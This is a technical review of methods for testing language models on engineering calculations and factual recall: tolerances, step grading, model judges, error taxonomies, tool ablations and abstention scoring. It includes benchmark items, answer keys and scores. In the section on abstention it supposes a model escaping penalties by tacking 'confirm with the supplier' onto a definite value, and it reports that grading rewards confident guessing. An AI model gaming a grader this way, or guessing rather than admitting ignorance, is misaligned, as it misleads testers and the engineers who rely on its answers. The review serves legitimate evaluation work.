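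Nusrat based each tolerance on how much small changes in the inputs altered the answer. For each problem type and difficulty, Nusrat used software to shift the decimal inputs of 300 examples at random by up to 0.05%, repeated this 20 times and recorded the largest change in each answer. The tolerance had to cover that change in 99% of the examples, plus the rounding of the final answer. For radioactive decay, these came to 0.82% and 0.50%, a total of 1.32%. Nusrat then chose the next value up from a fixed list (0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5%), which gave 2%. Most other problems got 1%, and radiotherapy beam calibration got 0.5%. Yang and Wang also allow for each problem's numerical sensitivity. This approach seems better than using one percentage for every problem, since 2% can be too strict for a sensitive problem and far too loose for a simple one.

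Grading the same replies at several tolerances is useful because it shows how far off the wrong answers are. When Ran and colleagues widened their tolerance from 5% to 20%, six models' scores rose by only 1.9 to 3.4 points and their ranking did not change. Most of the wrong answers therefore missed the answer key by more than 20%, although suspect keys in 19 of the 67 problem templates probably account for some of these misses.

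In other tests, the exact tolerance matters a lot. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a distance correction in 19 of 20 problems from Nusrat on how long to run a radiotherapy beam. The omission raises the result by 3.0 to 6.5%, depending on the beam's energy. A 1% tolerance caught every case. A 5% tolerance would have passed the error at the lower energies, and a 10% tolerance would have passed it at every energy.

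A tolerance can also be too wide if the correct answers are close together. In the hardest beam-calibration problems, they vary so little that giving the same number every time would be marked correct on 29% of them, even with a tolerance of 0.5%. Nusrat found this by looking for the best constant answer to each type of problem, a check that takes little effort and that any tester can copy.

Checking a final answer against a tolerance can't catch a mistake whose effect is smaller than the tolerance. Nusrat listed 97 mistakes that a physicist might make and computed their effects. Leaving out the correction for the polarity of the measuring chamber, for example, never moved a full beam calibration outside the 0.5% limit. Larger mistakes can also go undetected if they cancel. GPT-6 Luna passed 7 of the 20 hardest calibration problems, but in 4 of those 7 replies it used the formula for the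 wrong type of beam and a wrong constant in a conversion, and the two errors offset each other. Only a check of the intermediate steps would have found these errors, which may not cancel on a different machine.

### Credit for intermediate steps

Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems*, had experts mark replies like exam papers, with half a point for each correct step. They considered it unfair for an otherwise correct solution to lose all its points over one arithmetic slip, and they had seen correct numbers reached through wrong reasoning. But marking by hand is slow, and they estimate that a score can vary by about half a point depending on the marker.

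ThermoQA automates the idea. The software compares each intermediate value with its own reference answer, and the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of the weights of the correct values}}{\text{sum of all the weights}}$$

In one problem about a combined gas and steam power plant, 15 enthalpies and temperatures have a weight of 1 each, six results for single components have a weight of 3 each, and the plant's net power and efficiency have a weight of 5 each, for a total of 43. A reply that gets only the net power and efficiency wrong scores 33/43, or 77%, although those are the two numbers an engineer would want. A reply that gets only the enthalpies and temperatures right scores 35%.

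A steam turbine shows how much the rule matters. Steam enters at 3 MPa and 350 °C and leaves at 75 kPa. The turbine's isentropic efficiency, the share of the ideal work that it actually delivers, is 85%. The work per kilogram is

$$w = 0.85\,(h_1 - h_{2s})$$

where h₁ is the enthalpy at the inlet and h₂ₛ the enthalpy at the exit of an ideal turbine. The actual exit enthalpy is h₂ = h₁ − w. In the invented reply below, the model remembers the inlet value correctly, gets h₂ₛ slightly wrong and makes no other mistake. The weights are those of the power plant problem, 1 for an enthalpy and 3 for the work of a component.

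| Value (kJ/kg) | Weight | Reference answer | Reply | Error | At ±2% | At ±0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet enthalpy h₁ | 1 | 3,116.1 | 3,116 | 0.0% | Pass | Pass |
| Ideal exit enthalpy h₂ₛ | 1 | 2,403.0 | 2,440 | 1.5% | Pass | Fail |
| Actual exit enthalpy h₂ | 1 | 2,510.0 | 2,541.4 | 1.3% | Pass | Fail |
| Work w | 3 | 606.1 | 574.6 | 5.2% | Fail | Fail |

If only the final answer counts, with a tolerance of ±2%, the reply scores 0%. With weighted steps and the same tolerance, it scores 3 out of 6, or 50%. Tightening the tolerance to ±0.5% lowers the weighted score to 1 out of 6, or 17%.

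The work value fails because it is calculated from a difference between two enthalpies. An error of 37 kJ/kg is 1.5% of the exit enthalpy but 5.2% of the 713 kJ/kg difference between the inlet and ideal exit enthalpies. A grader that allows 2% on the enthalpies can therefore give full credit to values that are too inaccurate for calculating the work.

Human markers would probably give more credit. Three of the four values follow correctly from what the model had at that point, so under the half-point rule of Loubet and colleagues the reply might get 1.5 points out of 2, or 75%. Software could do the same by recomputing each step from the model's earlier values, so that a single wrong number is not penalized several times. TPS-CalcBench, the heat-shield test mentioned earlier, sorts numerical errors into bands and grades the reasoning with a rubric.

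The right score depends on what the tester wants to know. An engineer who needs the turbine's work to within 2% can't use this reply, so 0% is the relevant score. A developer who wants to know what went wrong learns more from the steps. Publishing both scores takes almost no extra work, because the software has already extracted all the values.

### ThermoQA's scores in light of its rules

The table gives the average over three runs, as a percentage of the available credit. The composite score weights each tier by its number of problems.

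| Model | Property lookups | Components | Full cycles | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.4 | 92.1 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.8 | 90.8 | 89.7 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.9 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.5 | 89.2 | 81.0 | 87.4 |
| Grok 4 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 80.4 | 87.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 73.0 |

Every model did worse on full cycles than on lookups, but the drop ranged from 2.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 32.5 for MiniMax M2.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average on lookups but came third on cycles. Scores on fluid-property lookups would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a model to design a power plant. Partial credit probably makes the drop look smaller than it is. The 93.6% for Opus is an average share of the credit, and the share of cycles it got entirely right could be much lower.

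Most of the lost credit came from values missing from the reply. Düzkar reports that when a model did give a value, it was almost always within tolerance. Some of the missing values may be extraction failures, but errors also carry over from one step to the next. In the cycle problems, failures on the ideal exit enthalpy and the actual exit enthalpy were strongly correlated (0.94), as they would be in the turbine example at a strict tolerance.

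Near water's critical point, the errors were too large to pass under any reasonable tolerance. Above 373.95 °C and 22.064 MPa, liquid and vapour are no longer distinct, and just beyond these values small changes in temperature or pressure cause large changes in enthalpy. At 402 °C and 25.3 MPa, one model interpolated between memorised table values and got 1,887 kJ/kg, 27% below the reference answer of 2,585.8 kJ/kg. On the ten questions about this region, scores ranged from 45.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 89.5% for GPT-5.4.

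The lookup errors look like failures of recall. In preliminary experiments, giving the models access to the CoolProp property library raised lookup scores to nearly 100% but left cycle scores largely unchanged. An engineer who connects a model to such a library can therefore expect much better property values, but not necessarily better cycle analysis.

Scores also fell sharply on the component problems with R-134a, where the models scored 44–63%, against 75–98% on water. Düzkar attributes this to training data that contain many steam tables and few refrigerant tables. That is plausible, but there were only ten such problems, and most were about compressors, the hardest component for every model. A real compressor needs more than the ideal work, so the ideal work should be divided by the efficiency, but models often multiplied by it, as they would for a turbine. Setting the same component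 problems with each fluid would show how much of the gap comes from the refrigerant.

Step grading may also add to the R-134a gap. The problems state which convention sets the zero of enthalpy, but Düzkar found that models tended to use another one. That shifts every enthalpy by the same amount, about 148 kJ/kg for the two conventions in the tolerance table, but doesn't change the compressor's work, which is the difference between two enthalpies. Step grading therefore fails every enthalpy in a reply that would pass if only the work were graded.

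Some component problems that should have been harder got higher scores. Grok 4 scored 82.2% on problems that asked only for an energy balance and 94.3% on those that also asked for entropy generation and the loss of useful work. Düzkar attributes the higher scores to the extra steps being short, heavily weighted formulas that a model can easily apply to values it already has.

The absolute tolerance may be another cause. In the turbine example, the entropy generated is about 0.29 kJ/(kg·K). A tolerance of ±0.5 accepts any answer from −0.21 to 0.79, including negative values, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out. If the software applies the rule as Düzkar states it, the harder problems contain steps that a model can hardly fail. Düzkar has published all the replies, so anyone could check this by regrading them with a separate tolerance for each quantity.

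Newer models have since replaced all six of these. In Nusrat's tests of October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 got 99.3% to 100% of the medical calculations right without tools, at tolerances of 2% or less. The grader marked nine of their answers wrong. Three were decimal slips that made a dose ten times too large or too small, and two were errors of method. The other four failures came from the test itself, because the answers followed the official report on radiation shielding on points that the problems had misstated or left open. With only nine failures, a tester can read each reply in full.

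## Finding out where wrong numbers come from

A code tool would correct the arithmetic slip behind the 14.9 mm reply to the beam problem, but not the wrong formula behind the 2.0 mm reply. Anyone who wants to improve a model's answers, or to decide which to check by hand, needs to know which errors are most common. With hundreds of failures, the tester needs a consistent way to sort them and experiments to confirm that the sorting is right.

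### Sorting wrong answers by cause

Zheng and colleagues distinguish six types of error for TPS-CalcBench, their test of heat-shield calculations. The table illustrates each type with the beam example and adds a change to the test that should remove that error.

| Type of error | Example with the beam | Result | Change that should remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula choice | Uses the clamped-end formula | 2.0 mm | Supply the formula |
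| Misread parameter | Takes 10 kN/m as a total load of 10 kN | 1.7 mm | List the inputs separately, with labels |
| Unit | Enters 8,000 cm⁴ as 8,000 mm⁴ | 100 m | Give every input in newtons and millimetres |
| Arithmetic or rounding | Rounds 5/384 to 0.01 | 7.7 mm | Run the calculation in code |
| Implausible result | Reports a sag of 100 m without comment | 100 m | Ask for a check against the size of the beam |
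| Invented formula or constant | Multiplies by a "long-term factor" of 1.4 that no code contains | 14.1 mm | Supply the code and ask for the clause |

The 100 m reply appears twice because an implausible result is a symptom of some other error. The implausibility is still worth recording, since a 6 m beam can't sag 100 m and either the model or the user should have noticed. The 7.7 mm reply is more dangerous because nothing about it looks wrong.

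*From Scores to Steps* (2025) uses similar categories for medical calculations, where a misread parameter can be a correct value from the wrong date in a patient's notes. An engineer who gives a model both the old and new versions of a drawing runs the same risk.

A reply may contain several errors, so the tester needs a rule for which one to count. Gull and colleagues asked experts to record only the most fundamental error in each reply, with hallucination ranked as the most fundamental and calculation as the least. A reply with a wrong formula and an arithmetic slip therefore counts as a formula error. This rule can undercount calculation errors but never overcount them.

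Even a careful reader can misidentify the cause of a wrong number. One problem in *The ORCA Benchmark* asks what a 35-year-old with $40,000 will have at 67 after saving $500 a month at 7% interest, compounded annually. The expected answer is $1,009,919.76, and xAI's Grok 4 answered $1,056,211.38. The published explanation is that Grok overstated the growth of the initial $40,000 by about $48, but that can't account for a gap of $46,000. Crediting each year's savings at the start of the year instead of the end gives Grok's answer to the cent. The problem doesn't specify which to use, so the gap comes from a difference in assumptions, not an arithmetic slip. A tester can find such cases by recomputing the answer under each likely mistake or assumption and looking for a match.

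### Grading the result and the reasoning separately

Zheng and colleagues published TPS-CalcBench in April 2026. Its outcome score gives full credit for a number within 1% of the reference answer, 0.7 for one within 10%, 0.3 for one within 50% and 0 otherwise. Software checks the unit separately. A model judge (Google's Gemini 3 Pro) grades the reasoning using the problem, the reference solution and the reply, and awards 0, 1 or 2 marks on each of eight parts of a rubric.

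| Part of the rubric | What the judge looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Formula selection | The right governing equations | 20 |
| Parameter identification | All given values read and used correctly | 15 |
| Unit consistency | Consistent units throughout | 15 |
| Calculation accuracy | Correct arithmetic and algebra | 15 |
| Physical plausibility | Reasonable intermediate and final values | 10 |
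| Result interpretation | The physical meaning of the answer | 10 |
| Presentation | A logical, clear solution | 10 |
| Assumptions | Key assumptions stated and justified | 5 |

The rubric score is the sum of each weight times the fraction of marks earned, so it runs from 0 to 100. A reply that used the clamped-end formula for the beam but was otherwise perfect could score 80, although its number is off by 80% and earns no outcome credit. The rubric score therefore has to be read together with the outcome score.

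| Model | Within 1% | Within 10% | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.9% | 80.9% | 87.9 |
| GLM-5 | 47.1% | 76.4% | 79.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.9% | 66.2% | 77.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 61.9% | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 23.6% | 42.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 13.0 |

The lowest scores look suspicious. Of the 420 problems, 170 need only a single substitution into a formula, yet MiniMax M2.5 answered none of those 170 to within 1%. The same model earned 73% of the credit on Düzkar's thermodynamics test. A fault in extracting the model's answers seems at least as likely an explanation as the model getting every formula wrong.

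Between 10% and 14% of replies had a number within 10% of the reference answer but a rubric score below 70. Zheng and colleagues describe these as right answers with wrong reasoning, which is certainly true of some. In a proof about very high speeds, GPT-5.2 reached the expected conclusion using a theory that is valid only for moderate supersonic flow. But 25 of the 100 points are for assumptions, interpretation and presentation. A correct but terse calculation could lose all 25, and would then score below 70 if it lost more than 5 further points for an error in units.

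The judge also tagged the main errors in each reply. Formula selection was the most frequent tag, at about 18%, and hallucination accounted for about 14%. The two tags are hard to tell apart. Asked about gas entering a flow through a porous wall, GLM-5 derived a law for groundwater and Claude Opus 4.5 used equations for a fuel injector. Zheng and colleagues call both hallucinations, but the formulas are real and belong to other problems. Many replies have no tags because the judge's output was cut off, which happened in 160 of 400 cases for GPT-5.2.

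### What a model judge misses

To check the judge, a domain expert independently scored 62 replies. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for reading the parameters and 0.78 for selecting the formula. It was lower for arithmetic (0.71) and plausibility (0.68), where the judge's marks were also slightly too high, by 0.08 and 0.11 out of 2. The expert and the judge ranked six models in nearly the same order.

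These results came after Zheng and colleagues improved the judge's instructions. In a pilot with three replies, the judge's average score was 92 and the expert's was 65. Testers who write their own rubric will probably need a similar round of correction before they can rely on the judge.

Despite agreement on ordinary replies, a judge may still miss a wrong principle behind a right answer. Gull and colleagues tested this by planting errors in replies whose final answers were correct. Of 60 misstated rules, GPT-5 caught 20, Grok 4.6 caught 22 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught only 8. They did better on 60 planted arithmetic errors, catching 43, 52 and 43 respectively, and none flagged any of the 120 unaltered steps. Another judge, which was given the correct solution, still caught only 19 of the 60 misstated rules. A judge's report of an error is therefore worth following up, but a report of no errors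 is weak evidence that the formula was right.

### Changing one condition at a time

An experiment can test a suspected cause without anyone having to interpret the reply. The tester runs the same problems twice, changing one condition between runs, and compares the results problem by problem. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems. With a calculator, it solves 6 of the 20 it had failed but gets 1 new problem wrong. Its score rises by five points, and arithmetic errors probably caused the 6 failures. A reply with both a wrong formula and an arithmetic error will stay wrong if the tester fixes only one of them, so another run with both fixes is useful.

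Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 unaided, with Python executing each arithmetic step, and with a one-page sheet of the test's 20 most common formulas.

| Model | Condition | Change in rubric score | Answers within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Unaided | – | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Calculator | +2.1 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Formula sheet | +2.3 | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unaided | – | 33.3% |
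| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Calculator | +2.7 | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Formula sheet | +5.0 | 40.5% |

With the calculator, more than 60% of Sonnet 4.5's answers were still off by more than 1%. If arithmetic slips had caused most of the wrong answers, the calculator would have removed most of them. The formula sheet helped the model more, and the calculator did not change its scores for formula selection. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is choosing the formula and recognising the type of flow.

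That reading is reasonable for Sonnet 4.5 but less so for GPT-5.2, which gained more correct answers from the calculator than from the sheet. The rubric scores can't be used to settle the question, because the rubric's weights limit how many points a calculator can add. GPT-5.2 already had 1.84 of 2 marks for arithmetic, so perfect arithmetic would have added only 1.2 points directly. Sonnet 4.5 gained 5.0 points with the sheet, but only 1.2 of them came from better formula selection, where its mark rose by 0.12, and the rest came from other parts of the rubric.

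The experiment was probably small, too. Zheng and colleagues don't give the number of problems, but all six percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 42. If that was the sample, each model solved two more problems with the calculator, while with the sheet GPT-5.2 solved one more and Sonnet 4.5 solved three more. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

In a broader test of six models, software retrieved relevant equations, with their conditions of use, from a library of 847. Rubric scores rose for all six, by 2.4 points for GPT-5.2 and by about 15 for Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. This supports the idea that weaker models lack the formulas, although four of the six had no matching calculator run. Rubric scores can also rise with little change in formula selection or arithmetic. This happened when a prompt made Sonnet 4.5 state its assumptions, check plausibility and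 interpret the result, which raised its score by 7.2 points, more than the formula sheet did.

Gull and colleagues found that calculation errors caused most of the wrong answers they examined on the EngTrace problems. Three experts read each of 137 answers from four models that had been marked wrong. By majority vote, they attributed 87 to calculation errors, 23 to wrong formulas or principles, 13 to errors of setup or assumption, 4 to sign errors and 3 to hallucinations. They attributed none to unit errors. The experts found no error in the remaining 7, which had been graded incorrectly.

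Their experiments only partly fit these interpretations. Supplying the equations raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, the model with the most conceptual errors, from 81% to 88%, and made no clear difference to GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Sonnet 5. But offering Python made no clear difference, even to GPT-5.4 mini, whose wrong answers were mostly calculation errors. Using GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before replying, raised its accuracy from 86% to 96%.

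The Python result probably occurred because the models could choose when to use the tool. Sonnet 5 called it on about two thirds of the problems, whereas in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, Python executed every step. Testers should therefore make the tool compulsory if they want to isolate arithmetic, and leave it optional if they want to predict ordinary use.

### Handing the equation to a solver

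Some equations have no closed solution. To find a satellite's position, for example, one may have to solve

$$E - 0.6\sin E = 0.6$$

for the angle E. Newton's method starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly by

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - \frac{f(x_n)}{f'(x_n)}$$

where f is the left side minus the right side and f′ its slope. Starting at 0.6, it gives 1.271, 1.152 and 1.147 radians, which is correct to three decimals. Each step needs a sine, a cosine and a division, so a model that writes only the final number has a lot to get right.

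*Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?* (Kodathala and Vunnam, 2026) tested six models on 100 such problems in two ways. The models either gave the number directly or wrote the equation and a starting guess, which a solver then used to find the number by Newton's method. The average error ranged from 77% to 124% across models for direct answers, and from 23% to 30% with the solver. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the largest error without the solver and the smallest with it.

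Nearly all of this improvement comes from 16 problems about diodes, on which the average error fell from 510% to 35%. On the other 84 problems, it fell only from about 28% to 24%. Kodathala and Vunnam blame the exponential in the diode equation, which turns a small error in voltage into a large error in current. But the problems ask for the voltage, which even a large error in current barely changes. In their example, the answer is 0.696 volts, and the usual rule of thumb, 0.7 volts, is within 1%. For the range of inputs they describe, answering 0.7 volts every time would never be wrong by much more than 50%.

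An average error of 510% therefore needs another explanation, such as faulty reference answers or models reporting the voltage across the wrong component. The heat problems also suggest faulty reference answers. Finding a temperature from the wavelength at which a body radiates most strongly takes a single division, yet the average error was 17% even with the solver.

Two details of the method also favoured the solver. The solver stopped once it came within 0.0001 of the reference answer, which a real user would not have. Both the reference answers and the solver's results were rounded to three decimals, so a correct direct answer of 0.00142 would count as 42% too large against a reference answer of 0.001. The experiment doesn't show how much a solver improves results, but the general advice to use one for such equations is still sound. A solver gives an accurate solution to a correct equation,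 so any remaining error must come from the equation, the choice of root or the reference answer.

### Everyday calculations and shared failures

*The ORCA Benchmark* covers 500 everyday problems in fields such as health, finance and physics. Most of its authors work for Omni Calculator, whose online calculators supplied the reference answers. In October 2025, they tested five models through their ordinary chat interfaces. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63% of the problems correctly, Grok 4 almost as many, DeepSeek V3.2 52%, ChatGPT-5 49% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45%.

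Rounding or precision problems accounted for 35% of the errors and calculation mistakes for 33%. Wrong formulas made up 13%, wrong assumptions 12%, misread parameters 5% and hallucinations 0.1%. In one case of a misread parameter, a circuit had seven lamps and a total current of 5 mA. Sonnet 4.5 took the 5 mA as the current through each lamp and got 294 mW instead of 42 mW.

The models tended to fail on the same problems. The correlation between their results, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, ranged from 0.38 for ChatGPT-5 and Gemini to 0.65 for Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek. If Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek failed independently, both would be wrong on 26% of the problems, but with a correlation of 0.65 the figure is about 42%. A second model is therefore a weaker check than its accuracy suggests, although two wrong models may still give different numbers. Some of the overlap probably comes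 from problems that leave an assumption open, like the one about retirement savings.

### Why the error counts disagree

| Source | Problems | Models and conditions | Most common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The ORCA Benchmark* | Everyday calculations, graded to the displayed digit | Five models of October 2025, chat interfaces | Rounding 35%, calculation 33% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Graduate-level hypersonic flow, full credit within 1% | Models of 2025 and early 2026, no tools | Formula selection 18% of tags, hallucination 14% |
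| Gull and colleagues | Exam-style problems in five branches of engineering | Four models of 2025 and 2026, default settings, no tools | Calculation 64% of wrong answers |

Much of the difference comes from grading. One ORCA problem asks for the value of $50,000 after 18 months at 5%, compounded weekly. DeepSeek's answer was $1.82 too low, an error of 0.003%, and ORCA marked it wrong. ChatGPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also failed, with errors of about 0.03%. TPS-CalcBench would have given all three full credit, so small rounding errors can't show up in its results.

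A model's errors also depend on the subject. GPT-5.2 had a rubric score of 93 on Newtonian flow theory, which is in many textbooks, and 12 on viscous interaction, a specialist topic. The same tendency appears within a single test, EngTrace, where wrong formulas or principles made up 3% of the experts' verdicts on easy problems and 28% on advanced ones, while the share of calculation errors fell from 88% to 57%. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), a study of models that also read diagrams, reports that arithmetic errors were common in every field, while other errors varied by field. In fluid mechanics, these were mainly wrong formulas and boundary conditions.

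An engineer can reasonably expect most errors on familiar problems to be slips, and code or a solver will remove many of them. On specialist problems, the formula is the first thing to check. The exact percentages shouldn't guide a choice of model today, because newer versions have replaced most of the models tested.

### Arithmetic without tools

When a wrong answer looks like an arithmetic error, the model may instead have misread the numbers. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) separated these two causes by giving models the same multiplications as text, images and sound. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time but often multiplied them wrongly. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, measured as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. This measure is 16 (4 × 4) for 47 × 36 and 100 for two five-digit numbers without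 zeros. Above 100, accuracy was often close to zero.

Researchers don't yet agree on how models do arithmetic internally. Balter and colleagues found signs that two Qwen models tend to multiply by splitting a number into parts, for example computing 47 × 36 as 40 × 36 + 7 × 36. Training them to follow a particular procedure made them less accurate. Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for each digit position, but they consider the question open and mention a rival account in which models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like turning a clock hand.

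A model can also get a long sum wrong even if each addition is correct. In an example from *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a model correctly listed nine numbers to add, but then included one 48 twice and got 640 instead of 592. Checking each line of its addition with a calculator would have missed the error, because every line was correct. In a structural calculation, the same mistake would mean counting a load twice. Using code to add the original list would avoid this error.

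Recent models make far fewer errors on ordinary engineering problems. Gull and colleagues tested models without tools and found a wrong calculation in the working of only 0.6% of the correct answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the top scorer. That share was 14% for Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 98.7%, though it also showed more of its arithmetic. GPT-5.4 scored 99.7% on a smaller set with its reasoning mode on. When models score this high, a test of a few hundred problems yields too few failures to sort by cause. If a model fails on 0.5% of problems, collecting 50 failures takes about 10,000 problems, which in practice have to be generated from templates.

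## Testing factual recall and the choice not to answer

An otherwise error-free calculation still gives a wrong result if the model recalls a constant incorrectly. A property library can supply many constants, and in Düzkar's thermodynamics test it almost eliminated lookup errors. But engineers also ask about clause numbers, product limits and unusual materials that no connected library covers, so the model has to rely on memory. A recall test measures how often its answers from memory are right and what it does when it can't recall the fact.

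### Asking for a fact and grading the reply

The tester asks the model a short question without giving it access to documents, search or code, and compares the reply with a reference answer. The question must state everything the answer depends on. "What is the yield strength of S355 steel?" has no single answer, because the European standard requires 355 MPa for plates up to 16 mm thick but 345 MPa for those between 16 and 40 mm.

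*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis built its recall test. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities, and science and engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then reworded or dropped the ambiguous ones. One dropped question asked how much copper a certain mine would produce at full capacity if copper cost 70 cents a pound. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from several companies to keep the test difficult.

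Each model is told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Another language model then gives each answer one of four grades. In the example question, the model must give the higher heating value of coal coke (the energy released by burning it) in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

| Grade | When it applies | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The reply matches the reference answer | 24.8 |
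| Partly correct | The reply is accurate but at the wrong level of detail | 25 |
| Incorrect | The reply contradicts the reference answer | 28.0 |
| Abstained | The reply gives no answer, or admits not knowing | Not certain without checking a table |

The second grade causes the most trouble with numbers. A reply of 25 is within 1% of 24.8 and would pass the 2% tolerance that Düzkar used. The instructions to the grading model are also inconsistent. Under them, 100.2 million is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but 28.1 million is only partly correct when the reference answer is 28 million. For physical quantities, a numerical tolerance avoids the problem. It has to be wide enough to cover differences between handbooks, since some give 200 GPa for the stiffness of steel and others 210 GPa. Clause numbers and part codes need an exact match.

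Graders also need a rule for what counts as an abstention. Jackson and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it admits not knowing but names two candidates, one of them right. That seems fair, because the reader knows to check. But a definite value followed by advice to "confirm with the supplier" should count as an answer, because otherwise a model could avoid every penalty by adding that phrase.

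### Why training leaves gaps on rare facts

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large body of text. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant that answers questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead a model to make false statements even if every sentence in the text were true.

Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements about the densities of materials. Steel and water appear many times, but 200 of the statements concern materials that appear only once. If the next question is drawn from the same mix, the chance that it concerns a material the text never mentions is about 20%, the share of one-off statements, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A material that appeared once could easily have been left out, so a large number of one-offs suggests that many other materials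 were left out by chance.

On those questions, the model has nothing to recall. The text it imitates mostly states values and contains few admissions of ignorance, so the model produces a plausible density, which is probably wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model will be wrong on at least about 20% of such questions. Facts that appear only once in the training data matter because they indicate how many facts are missing from it, not because models forget them.

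The full result, which holds with 99% probability, is

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where s is the share of one-off statements, m the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N the number of training statements and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. Birthdays are the standard example, with m = 364. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the lower limit is about 18%, less δ. If N is one million, the limit drops below 8%. The simple version of the rule is therefore accurate only for very large collections of facts.

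The result follows from a more general comparison between writing statements and judging them. Anyone can use a language model as a judge by calling a statement true if the model assigns it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of a model's written statements that are false is at least about twice its error rate as a judge on an equal mix of true and false statements. For example, a model that knows nothing about someone's birthday will misjudge half of the statements about it, so almost every birthday it writes will be wrong.

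The proof treats facts as arbitrary, with no pattern a model could use to work out one it hasn't seen. That describes clause numbers, part codes and test dates well, but physical properties less well. A model that had never read the density of brass with 70% copper and 30% zinc could estimate it from the densities of the two metals as about 8.3 g/cm³, within 3% of the measured 8.5. The limit therefore probably overstates errors on densities and is more accurate for invented code clauses. The proof also assumes that users ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it, so specialists who mostly ask about unusual alloys will see more errors than the formula predicts.

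In *What do Large Language Models know about materials?*, Ehrenhofer, Wallmersperger and Cuniberti (2025) tested models that had only been pretrained. They asked for the melting points of the chemical elements and compared the replies with a standard data package. Among models with one, two and three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), the larger ones recalled more values correctly. But all three gave a melting point for helium, which stays liquid at normal pressure however cold it gets. The models also gave melting points for elements that decay too quickly for anyone to measure one.

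Kalai and colleagues predict this behaviour, although the test format encouraged it. The prompt began with two completed examples, the value of pi and the melting point of ice, so the obvious continuation was another number. Ehrenhofer and colleagues suggest adding an instruction or an example for cases where no value exists. The question should also specify the pressure, because helium does freeze at about 25 times atmospheric pressure. These models were small even for July 2025, and few engineers would consult a model without post-training, so the experiment is mainly useful for showing what post-training has to correct.

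Post-training can correct much of this hallucination. In the formula, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but has a large δ, because it imitates the text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models that imitate their text well. A program with a database, a calculator and the default reply "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

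### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even if models can learn to abstain, many still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers try to do well on. Most of these award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns an average of p points, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". In an informal trial, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with instructions to answer only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates.

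They propose putting a confidence target t in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term pt appears on both sides and cancels, leaving p > t. The break-even point is therefore exactly the stated target. The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of p.

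| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | p = 60% | p = 80% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at 67%.)

Kalai and colleagues think a public test can't practically base its penalty on real harm, because the harm depends on the user. A company testing a model for its own work can do so roughly. Suppose a right value saves an engineer 10 minutes of looking it up, while a wrong one causes 190 minutes of rework. A wrong answer is then 19 times as bad as a right one is good, which gives a penalty of 19 and a corresponding target of 95%.

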